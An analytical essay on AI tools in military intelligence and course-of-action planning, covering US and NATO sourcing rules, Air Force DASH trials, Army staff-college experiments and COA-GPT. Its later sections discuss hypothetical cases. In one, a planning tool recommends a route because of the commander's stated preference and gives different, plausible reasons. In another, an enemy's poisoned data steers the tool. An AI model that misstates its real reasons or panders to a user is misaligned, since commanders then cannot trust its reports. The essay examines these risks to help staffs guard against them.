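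Suppose the driver has reported accurately several times before. His sighting fits with radio traffic from enemy engineers, but nobody else has seen the equipment. His report is a B2. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by Pangea Research, explains that this grade means the source has a strong record and the information is consistent with other reporting but lacks independent confirmation. If a drone then films the equipment, the information becomes a 1 and the driver remains a B. Officers grade the source and the information separately because a source's record does not determine whether a particular report is true.

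This separation matters when a model summarises reports. If one AI tool summarises the driver's sighting and a second tool cites the summary, the staff has three documents that mention bridging equipment but only one witness, so the information is still graded 2. An officer should therefore take the grade from the original report, never from the number of times the claim appears in the planning file.

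### Whom the rules bind

ICD 203 applies to the Intelligence Community as the National Security Act defines it, and to any other body that the President or the relevant officials add. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency clearly have to follow it. The Act also includes the "intelligence elements" of the armed services, but the directive mentions neither a joint command's intelligence staff nor a brigade's intelligence section. For those staffs, it is safest to treat ICD 203 as a benchmark that a commander can adopt, unless service or command rules make it binding. Adopting it doesn't require long papers, because ODNI lets analysts apply the standards to suit the product's purpose and deadline.

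The companion directive on sources, ICD 206, binds the same community but covers only the product types each agency designates. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, as the directive is titled, those products must convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. A slide comparing courses of action would not normally qualify.

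The grading code is part of a NATO standardisation agreement and a US Army field manual, so even a brigade's collectors may well use it to grade their reports. A commander could therefore receive a carefully sourced assessment from a national agency, well-graded reports from his own soldiers, and a paragraph from his staff that combines them without having to meet any comparable standard.

### Rules on citing AI-generated material

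On 2 December 2024 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which covers how to cite public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence, which analysts derive entirely from the first two. According to Federal News Network, the standard is unclassified and replaced a 2017 document that was not public. The 2017 version did not mention AI, and Pangea Research describes ICS 206-01 as the first to set citation requirements for AI, from programs that recognise objects in images to generative models.

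An analyst has to cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, includes the tool's name, the model version and its settings, where the training data came from, and performance figures such as precision and recall. Precision and recall make sense for a program that looks for tanks in satellite images, where precision is the share of its detections that are tanks and recall is the share of the tanks that it finds. Training data and performance figures are much harder to supply for a commercial language model, because its maker may not disclose the data and nobody has a precision figure for a paragraph about an enemy's intentions.

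Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* presents ODNI's example for generative AI as an example of a source descriptor, the mandatory note on what affects a source's quality or credibility. The example records the platform and the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It is a weak descriptor because readers can see what the analyst typed but not whether the model's citations were real. Running the prompt again may not settle this, since a different model version or different system instructions can change the output.

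Two other rules in ICS 206-01 would help more. When a provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created the data and any changes others made to it. If a rapidly changing source shaped the conclusions, the analyst must keep a record of that source for at least a year. It would be sensible to read this as requiring the analyst to save a language model's output itself.

A brigade gets much of its information about the enemy from its own patrols, drones and intercepts, which a standard on public and commercial information does not cover. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, is broader. Recipients of Intelligence Community data must be told, for example through a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" it, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. Personnel remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able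 to challenge and reject its recommendations. Agencies must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must also design and deploy AI so that staff can still follow ICD 203 and ICD 206.

ICD 505 exempts AI that a department supplies to its own intelligence element if the element doesn't use it for intelligence purposes and it doesn't run on Intelligence Community networks. A Pentagon tool that drafts a COA could qualify. Using the same tool to assess where the enemy will attack would very likely be an intelligence purpose, although the directive would still bind only members of the community.

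These rules may change soon. The archived list in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* carries a notice that all the policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. In March 2026, ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). In June, a presidential memo pushed national-security agencies to move faster (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). ICD 505 takes its risk rules from an October 2024 memorandum, so anyone relying on them should check that they are still in force.

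Congress also enacted a law in December 2025 that covers AI officers, the sharing of AI systems and performance tracking, but the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) mentions no citation rule. The intelligence bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) drafted in May is more relevant because it has a section on "clear labeling" of AI outputs in targeting work. An officer who saw such a label would know that a machine was involved but would still need the evidence behind the output.

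### A model's sentence about the enemy

Suppose a planning tool writes, "The enemy will probably attack in the north", and then recommends a COA that puts the reserve there. Under ICD 203 that sentence would need something like this around it:

> The enemy will probably (55–80%) attack in the north. A driver saw bridging equipment on the northern road at dawn (B2), and drone video from last night shows artillery moving the same way. Our confidence is low because only one person saw the equipment. We assume the enemy has no other bridging equipment. The movement could also be a feint. Engineers or bridging equipment on the southern road would make a northern attack less likely.

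A model could write that paragraph as easily as it wrote the sentence, so an officer has to check the paragraph against the file. He should open the driver's report and the video and confirm that both exist and show what the paragraph claims. He also has to confirm that B2 is the grade the collector gave, and he should look for reports the model left out, particularly any from the south.

The assumption that the enemy has only one set of equipment needs its own check. If there is a second set, the sighting in the north is little evidence against an attack in the south. The intelligence section may have a record of how many sets the enemy's engineers own, which would make the assumption unnecessary.

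The feint is harder to deal with. An enemy who wanted to deceive the brigade would move bridging equipment and artillery north in plain view, and an enemy who meant to attack there might do the same. Both reports fit either explanation, so the officer should ask what the enemy would do only in a real attack, such as bringing up the infantry who would have to cross first. Until someone looks for such signs, the "probably" depends largely on what the analysts already believed about the enemy.

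The last sentence of the paragraph is useful only if someone is watching the southern road. If the brigade has no drone or patrol there, the staff should tell the commander, because the assessment would not change even if the enemy's engineers had already arrived.

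## How good have AI-generated courses of action been in trials?

An officer can take much longer to check a model-written paragraph against the planning file than the model took to write it. A staff that knew how often a tool's plans work could decide where to focus its checking. The US Air Force, Army and Marine Corps have all tried AI in planning, but they measured different things, and some of the trials produced no courses of action.

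### DASH-2: choosing weapons in seconds

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are short experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build tools for one decision in the Air Force's model of command and control, and military operators use the tools in a simulation. In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the decision was which available weapon system could best destroy an identified target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part.

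Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per COA. But these COAs only matched aircraft and weapons to targets, whereas a brigade's COA has to cover the whole mission.

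Claude also said that not all of the machines' COAs were completely viable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes him as saying that some would need "just a little bit more" to become viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. He expected people to keep judging each COA for the foreseeable future. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more upbeat and puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the difference in tone. Both descriptions could be right, since the people made mistakes too.

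The only percentage reported is for one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. His figure is an estimate, because nobody had yet run the corrected algorithm in the trial.

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and no crew has time to find them. The tools ranked their solutions, so an operator would mostly care whether the top few worked, but neither Henley nor DefenseScoop reports how often those did.

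The software often also gave reasons for its rankings, which made the operators more confident. The reported results cover only the recommendations, so it is hard to know whether the reasons justified that confidence.

### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

The task in DASH-3, in September 2025, was closer to a staff's own work. According to a solicitation on BidNet Direct, a government tender site, the tool starts with a weapon that someone has already matched to a target, works out what support the weapon needs, and builds the sequence of events that gets every participant into place and out again. For a bomber, the support might include refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences.

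Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* says that the Air Force evaluated the COAs, but neither it nor Henley names the judges, lists their criteria or says whether the judges knew which COAs came from software. A COA rated "viable" may therefore not have passed NATO's five viability tests. For example, a strike could be feasible but lose more aircraft than a commander would accept.

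The Air Force also didn't identify the companies or say what kind of program won. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs) but remained wary of them, particularly with large language models. Some of the tools may therefore have used language models, but the best one could equally have been an optimiser, which suits a problem of fuel, timing and routes. A headquarters that is thinking of asking a chatbot for COAs can't rely on the 97 per cent figure.

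The comparison also sets the best machine against typical human performance. Seven teams built tools, but Henley gives a viability figure only for the best one. Picking the tool with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced viable COAs 80 per cent of the time, and judges scored 20 COAs from each, the chance that at least one tool would score at least 90 per cent is about four in five. Luck on that scale would not explain a gap between 97 and 48 per cent, so the best tool probably did beat these crews. But the result doesn't show how well the other six tools perform, and a headquarters might buy one of those.

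Ohlund offered several caveats to Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of real data.

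The software received the same briefing, but the company with the best result had first adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written parts into a form its program could use. The "under one minute" figure doesn't include that work, which somebody in a real headquarters would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

I would not dismiss the human result, though.

Staffs in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems while tired and short of time, and a tool that retains all 20 pages would help them. But the 48 per cent can't be used to estimate what a trained staff would achieve on familiar problems.

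The simulation did not include weather, so people announced its effects, such as an airfield closure. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that were a good foundation to build on. She may have used one of the weaker tools, or the judges may have passed courses of action that still needed work.

Even if the 97 per cent figure were reliable, staff would still have to check the COAs. If a tool offers ten COAs for a problem and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that all ten are viable is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, so roughly one set in four would contain at least one that isn't. Viability also only qualifies a COA for comparison with others, and DASH-3's headline figure doesn't measure whether a tool could pick the best of several viable COAs. Ohlund said that generating COAs was one of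 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Later Air Force rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that different companies built the three tools in each simulation and that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory connected them.

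A chain like this can pass errors along. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody catches mistakes between steps, all three are right about 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure drops to 73 per cent.

Captain Adam Sochia, one of the operators, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from practice. The software also changed during the two weeks, because the operators served as "expert evaluators" with the developers sitting directly behind them, as Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it means the operators were not independent judges of its plans.

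Henley gives no viability percentage for MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in the summer that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends mirrored the previous results.

Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) confirms that teams again built tools to generate COAs at another DASH in July. In that article, Henley describes software that measured the crews' performance as they worked, but gives no figures for the quality of the plans. It also quotes Ohlund as saying the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Judges will find those harder to score, because two competent officers may have good reasons to disagree about which COA is best.

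### Trials in staff colleges and brigades

The Army's trials are closer to ordinary staff work but much smaller. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Thad Weist, an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff College, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there, compare two teams working on the same scenario. Fourteen students did mission analysis largely by hand in about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. Two students using AI agents (language models set up for particular jobs) took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half that time setting up the agents.

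Neither team was developing COAs, which is the next step. The AI team divided the work among four agents:

- One read all the scenario documents and doctrine and produced running estimates, tasks, assumptions and risks.
- One read the intelligence annex, the base order and the relevant doctrine, and described the terrain and the enemy.
- One combined their outputs into a timeline, a mission statement and proposed evaluation criteria for COAs.
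- One turned everything into a briefing.

Weist and Kepley rate the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students', or 90 per cent when the slides that relied on visuals are excluded. The intelligence section scored 30 per cent because the agent could describe a map overlay but not draw one. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which was already old by then, so a current model might do better.

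A more basic problem is that the rating treated the students' work as the right answer, since a score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with their products. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's mission statement was clearer than the students', but greater clarity could not raise its score. They don't name a rater or explain how much each missing item lowered the score.

One of the missing items was a risk assessment, which the paper attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. A commander who heard that a briefing was "90 per cent equivalent" might assume that it lacked only minor details, when it could lack an assessment of the risk he was about to accept.

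The agent that wrote the briefing also never saw the scenario documents. If an earlier agent had misread a deadline in the order, the briefing agent would have had nothing to check it against and would have put the wrong deadline on a slide. A better language model would not fix this, because it still could not read the order. The two students could have opened the order themselves, and anyone presenting such a briefing would need to do so.

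Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, describe an intelligence exercise at the same college. A student group without an intelligence officer gave a commercial model, Claude, 40 successive reports about an enemy and asked which of five possible plans the enemy was following. At the end, the model rated one plan 60–65 per cent likely, another 30–35 per cent, and the rest below 5 per cent.

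The students thought the model gave too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment, which pointed to the rival plan. The model's report listed heavy bridging first among the evidence for that plan, on the grounds that an enemy would not commit so much of it to an attack meant only to hold defenders in place. The disagreement was over how much this should count against the movement of troops and aircraft elsewhere. The students could have changed the weights, but they let the model continue so that they would have a contrary view to argue with.

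Noll and McConnell don't report which plan the enemy was following. Even if they had, one exercise couldn't show who weighed the evidence better, because a plan that deserves a 60 per cent probability will still be the wrong one four times in ten.

The brigade at Fort Polk built its COAs by hand, so its experience is evidence only of drafting errors, such as the inverted phase lines. In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains call such polished mistakes "hidden confidence" and warn that any of them could have led to a missed link-up or friendly fire. The captains had a reliable connection and no enemy trying to cut it. They want every brigade to name who validates each type of product before it adopts AI tools.

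Naming the right person may be difficult. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students at the Marine Corps' staff college used a language model most in mission analysis and were keener to use it outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for instance, turned to it when he had to plan logistics. Students therefore relied on the model where they were least able to spot a subtle mistake. The college didn't judge the trial by the quality of the plans, so the trial doesn't show how good they were.

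The closest test of a ground staff's COA development is by Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*. They adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to develop COAs for a battalion and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It could produce effective plans for specific scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, handled graphics poorly and gave inconsistent outputs. Inconsistency makes a plan harder to justify. If the tool recommends a slow route one time and a fast one the next from the same inputs, a good argument for either route doesn't explain why the staff should brief that one instead of the other.

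### COA-GPT and what its score left out

An older experiment shows how much results depend on the choice of measure. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had versions of GPT-4 write plans for a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026.

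A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge. The average score of the best version of COA-GPT was 3.4 per cent lower than a human expert's. The researchers ran 50 simulations for each version, but these came from only five plans, each played ten times in a game with little randomness. The human gave orders throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. This may be why its plans lost more friendly units than any other method.

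The score also weighted enemy losses against friendly ones, a judgement that belongs to a commander. A plan that destroyed ten enemy units and lost eight of its own earned the same 20 points from combat as one that destroyed three and lost one. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the score gave no points for completing the mission, which was to seize the objective.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares these measures to the body count in Vietnam, where American commanders reported enemy dead as a sign of progress. Units inflated the figures, which couldn't measure the enemy's determination. He cites a study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count effective. He argues that COA-GPT's score likewise leaves out morale, civilians, bad information and chance. He warns that its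 plans may suit the simulation but fail in reality, which he calls "tactical overfitting", and that the numbers may give commanders a false sense of objectivity.

Gallitelli is right about the score, but his comparison with Vietnam is a little harsh. Goecks and Waytowich counted friendly losses separately, which is how they found the plans' main weakness, and they acknowledged that the enemy was too simple because it mostly held fixed positions. Gallitelli doesn't want staffs to give up numbers or tools like this one, and he values being able to explore dozens of COAs quickly. His warning applies to any trial that reduces a plan to one figure, and it would apply to the 97 per cent in DASH-3 if a commander took "viable" to mean "wise".

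COA-GPT's instructions also required the model to explain why each COA was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. The model had to write these explanations before anyone had simulated the plans, so a plan that lost badly would have come with the same kind of argument as one that won. Goecks and Waytowich scored the battles but not the explanations.

### What a track record can justify

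If independent judges in a much better trial examined hundreds of COAs for realistic convoy problems and found 97 per cent of one tool's COAs viable, a commander would have a good reason to let his staff use the tool for convoy planning. He might also reasonably prefer it to a tired officer who had never planned a convoy.

The 97 per cent applies to a new COA only if the new problem resembles those in the trial. If the trial used clean, current data and the brigade's fuel figures are three days old, the true rate could be much lower, and the trial can't show by how much. The same is true if the enemy has changed tactics or the company has updated the model.

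The record also can't help the commander choose between two COAs from the same tool, because the same 97 per cent figure applies to both. To choose between a slow route and a fast one, he needs to know the likely losses, how many hours each route takes and how much ammunition the force will have left at the end.

Soldiers rely on track records all the time, and this is reasonable for fast, repetitive decisions. A gunner trusts a laser rangefinder without knowing how it works, and a commander trusts a logistics officer who has been right for two years. In an air battle, a crew may have seconds to choose a weapon and may have no time to consider anything but the track record. But a rangefinder supplies only one fact for a plan, and people can test it against known distances as often as they like. The commander can also ask the logistics officer about today's fuel, and would expect an answer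 about the current supply rather than the officer's record.

A good record is still useful when a staff decides how much checking to do. Suppose the staff's own check catches 80 per cent of unviable COAs and never rejects a viable one. If *v* is the share of the tool's COAs that are viable, then the chance that a COA is viable once it has passed the check is

*v* / (*v* + 0.2 × (1 − *v*))

| Viable before the check | Viable after passing it |
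|---|---|
| 97% | 99.4% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 48% | 82% |

With a tool at 97 per cent, the risk is small and the check removes most of it. At 70 per cent, about one in 12 COAs that passed the check would still fail, so the staff would want a stricter check before briefing one. A staff can't tell which row applies to it without knowing whether its problem resembles the trial.

The check can also use information that no trial contains. If engineers report that the bridge on the slow route collapsed an hour ago, that route is no longer feasible, even though the tool's record is still 97 per cent.

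## Does a commander need sound reasons, or a true account of how they were reached?

Suppose a planning tool recommends a slow route and the staff can find nothing wrong with its argument, but the tool actually recommended it because of a stray remark that the commander likes that route. People disagree about whether this matters. On the sound-reasons view, the commander needs only true facts, fair assumptions and an argument that supports the course of action, and he has all of them. On the faithful-account view, he also needs to know what produced the recommendation.

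### The case for sound reasons

A commander wants reasons so that he can tell whether a COA is good, and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. If engineers have measured the bridge and it will bear the trucks, that supports the slow route whether a colonel or a language model points it out. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly distinguished how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists could test the structure against the compounds benzene forms, so they didn't have to trust the dream.

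Human officers don't always know their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report that they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what could plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would. A plans officer who once survived an ambush might favour the slow route for that reason, yet sincerely say he chose it to save vehicles. The Army's briefing format never required him to prove that his stated reasons were his real ones, so it seems unfair to require this of a machine.

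Later work limits this comparison. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while they solve a problem, but that explanations they construct afterwards are less reliable. If so, the Army was right to have staff write down, during a wargame, the rationale for each action.

A faithful account might also be useless. A complete account of how a language model reached its plan would include billions of calculations. A short one might be that similar plans were common in its training text, which wouldn't tell the commander whether trucks can cross the bridge.

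### The case for a faithful account

An argument can be sound in everything it includes and still mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose 40 facts in the planning file bear on the choice of route and the tool cites six, all of them true. The commander can give those six a lot of weight if the tool chose them because they mattered most. But if it chose them because they favour the slow route, the other 34 may favour the fast one, and the tool's written justification would look the same either way.

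This affects how far a convincing argument should change the commander's mind. Let *a* be the chance that he would hear a convincing case for the slow route if it were the better one, and *b* the chance that he would hear one if it were the worse one. If he starts out thinking that either route is equally likely to be better, then after hearing the case he should put the probability that the slow route is better at

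*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a commander starts out thinking that a recommended route is as likely as not to be the better of two. A staff that compares the routes honestly might produce a convincing case 90 per cent of the time when the recommended route is better and 30 per cent of the time when it is worse. A convincing case then raises the probability that the route is better to 75 per cent. If a tool can write a convincing case for whichever route it happens to favour, both figures might be 95 per cent, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The commander then learns nothing from how convincing the case is. He can learn only from the facts in it, after someone has checked them and looked for the ones it omits.

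The staff also keeps using the reasons after the decision. NATO allows planners to link decision points, where the commander expects to choose again, to the plan's assumptions. These points then guide what the staff monitors. Suppose the tool recommends a slow route that takes nine hours, and its argument mentions only ambushes. It would have chosen the fast route if an old report hadn't given the unit at the far end ten hours of ammunition. If a new report lowers that figure to seven, the staff might not reopen the decision, because ammunition was never among the stated reasons.

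A commander can probe what a recommendation depends on by asking, "What would change your mind?" If a logistics officer answers "less than nine hours of ammunition", the commander knows to watch the ammunition supply. If the honest answer is "hearing that you prefer the fast route", the commander should give the recommendation very little weight.

An enemy could also exploit the gap between the tool's stated and real reasons. NATO tells its cyberspace planners to look for vulnerability to data poisoning, the corruption of data that a system relies on. If an enemy planted text that steered the tool towards the slow route, where enemy forces were waiting, the tool could still defend its choice with true statements about the dangers of the fast one.

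### What the plan depends on

The ammunition case supports the faithful-account view less than it first appears to. The staff can find out whether the slow route works with seven hours of ammunition by changing the figure and recalculating, without knowing anything about the model. For most decisions, the commander needs to know what the COA depends on, which is a separate question from what the tool's answer depended on.

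The same is true of value judgements. In the convoy formula, the recommendation changes at the point where one vehicle is worth one hour. The commander can decide for himself whether a vehicle is worth more than that, without having to find out what value a language model implicitly gave it.

But the staff has to think of testing the ammunition figure. Suppose a plan rests on 12 assumptions, the staff has time to test three, and only the ammunition figure would reverse the decision if wrong. Picking three at random gives the staff a 25 per cent chance of testing it. A faithful account of how a competent planner reached the plan would probably identify that figure, while an unfaithful one could lead the staff to recheck the ambush reports instead. A faithful account is therefore most valuable when the staff can't repeat much of the work, which is also when an AI tool is most tempting.

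### Sorting the requirements

A staff could confirm some requirements of planning doctrine and the analytic standards from the finished product alone. To confirm others, someone would have to repeat part of the work. A few concern how the recommendation was developed.

| Requirement | What can confirm it | In the convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| The COA is complete | Product alone | Does it give the units, route and start time? |
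| The COAs differ enough | Product alone | Are there two routes, or one with two refuelling stops? |
| Each COA faces the same criteria and weights | Product alone | Do losses count double for both routes? |
| The conclusion follows from the listed facts and assumptions | Product alone | Does the argument support the slow route? |
| The facts are true and none that matters is missing | Repeating the work | Open the reports and search the file |
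| The COA is feasible | Repeating the work | Recalculate the times and fuel |
| The assumptions are logical, realistic and necessary | Repeating the work | Could engineers inspect the bridge today? |
| The costs are acceptable | Repeating the work | The commander weighs three hours against three vehicles |
| The criteria came before the comparison | Faithful account or dated record | When did losses become the main criterion? |
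| The alternatives had a fair chance | Faithful account | Did anyone try to improve the fast route? |
| The staff discloses what decided the matter | Faithful account | Was it ambushes or the commander's known preference? |
| The briefer says candidly what would change the recommendation | Faithful account | Would new ammunition figures reverse it? |
| Analysts explain why a judgement changed | Faithful account | Was there a new report or only a new model version? |

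Eight of the 13 requirements don't depend on the recommender's account of how it reached its recommendation. They include the ones that would stop a convoy from running out of fuel, so requiring only sound reasons covers most of what keeps a plan from failing.

A staff can also replace part of the account in some of the other five. If the commander approves the criteria and someone saves them before the tool receives any COA, the date on the file shows that the criteria came first. The tool could still ignore them while writing as if it had applied them, so an officer would have to redo the scoring. For the alternatives, the chief of staff could order an officer to make the fast route as good as possible. This would give the commander a serious alternative, though it wouldn't show that the tool had been fair.

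The requirements on disclosure and candour are harder to replace because they concern the recommender itself. Recalculating can show that ammunition matters to the plan, but not whether it affected the tool's recommendation. A commander who only has to choose a route may not need to know this, but one who plans to use the tool again does, because a tool that based its recommendation on a stray remark today could do the same on a problem that nobody has time to recheck.

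### Traceability in American policy

One might expect rules on military AI to fill this gap. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) announced that the Defense Department had formally adopted five principles in February 2020. One is that AI should be traceable, which means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that its methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit.

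The traceability principle mainly concerns how people build and operate a system. An officer could know where the training data came from, who tested the model and which version he was using, and still not know why it recommended the slow route. Traceability would help him investigate, especially if someone had saved the model's inputs and outputs, but it wouldn't make the model's explanation faithful.

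The principle's current standing is also uncertain. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, redefined "Responsible AI" to cover freedom from ideological "tuning" and from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. The strategy mentions neither traceability nor the 2020 principles, but it orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. It clearly applies to planning tools, since one of its seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

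Two other parts of the strategy could weaken traceability. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from statute, and the 2020 principles are departmental policy. The department also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, so the documentation and test results that staffs have could be for an older model.

Defense One (2026) counts "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" the strategy aims to remove. That goes a little further than the strategy itself, which names obstacles such as data sharing, testing and contracting and covers responsible AI under a separate heading. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says more cautiously that the order on "any lawful use" implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

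The strategy's passage on ideology contains a phrase that could support the faithful-account view. The department wants models that give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Read literally, this would cover an officer's question about why a model recommended a route, but it would be a stretch to treat a phrase about ideology as a rule on explanations.

In June 2026, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which pushed national-security agencies to move faster on AI. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but doesn't mention traceability or explainability. The nearest term is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A staff could watch a tool's recommendations and switch it off when they went wrong without learning why it had made them.

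NSPM-11 also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. ODNI's directive on AI took its risk rules from that memorandum, so those rules have lost their original basis. Officials had 90 days, until early September, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and agencies then had to update their own rules. That policy is the first place to look for a current requirement.

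The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the memorandum preserves "clear lines of accountability". The memorandum itself makes commanders answerable for specific obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't specify what they must know about a recommendation before they accept it.

Neither the strategy nor the memorandum withdraws the 2020 principles by name. The notice of their adoption was still on a departmental website in June 2026, and in March the Department of the Air Force still listed the plan for putting responsible AI into practice. Old web pages are weak evidence that anyone enforces a rule. In their Modern War Institute article, however, the three captains from Fort Polk still cite the requirement that AI be traceable. The safest conclusion is that the traceability principle still formally exists, but a brigade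 shouldn't assume that its tools meet it.

Traceability also includes knowing who is responsible for a system, which has become harder to find out. The Pentagon recently renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new name doesn't change existing AI regulations, but that the office's website now lists only two leaders. In November, spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the Maven programme. A brigade can still name the officer who checked a COA, but it may struggle to find someone who can explain a software fault.

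The Department of Defense's better-known *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is little help here. It requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it applies to weapon systems, not to programs that recommend convoy routes. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the existing version doesn't cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it.

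In 2023, the United States launched an international declaration with a wider scope. It counts decision support systems as military AI, according to an official notice reposted by the 315th Airlift Wing. The declaration isn't legally binding.

### NATO and the United Kingdom

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for military AI. One of them, "explainability and traceability", is that AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that NATO revised the principles in July 2024. It also quotes the responsibility principle, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

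The word "appropriately" leaves most of the question open. An engineer repairing a planning tool needs to understand its software, while a commander may only need to know what data it used and where it tends to fail. Either could be an appropriate understanding, and neither requires the tool's stated reasons to be its real ones.

The United Kingdom's main directive on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose version 1.1 dates from 13 November 2024. The Cove summarises its standard as "appropriate human oversight". The directive implements the ethical principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy. One principle requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and that designers build in the means for them to do so.

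The British principle's reference to outputs brings it closer to a commander's needs, because a recommended COA is an output. Still, the principle doesn't clearly require a faithful account from the model. A staff could reasonably argue that understanding a recommendation requires knowing what it depends on, but they could learn that by recalculating the plan.

### What planning doctrine says about AI

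NATO's planning doctrine, AJP-5, adds very little on this question. Its annex on future planning considerations mentions AI in three places. The same line appears twice, under information and strategic communications, and tells planners to consider the "degree, areas, and focus" of AI and machine learning in decision-making based on data. The third mention tells them to consider integrating AI support for targeting. The doctrine's instructions for developing, comparing and choosing COAs don't mention AI.

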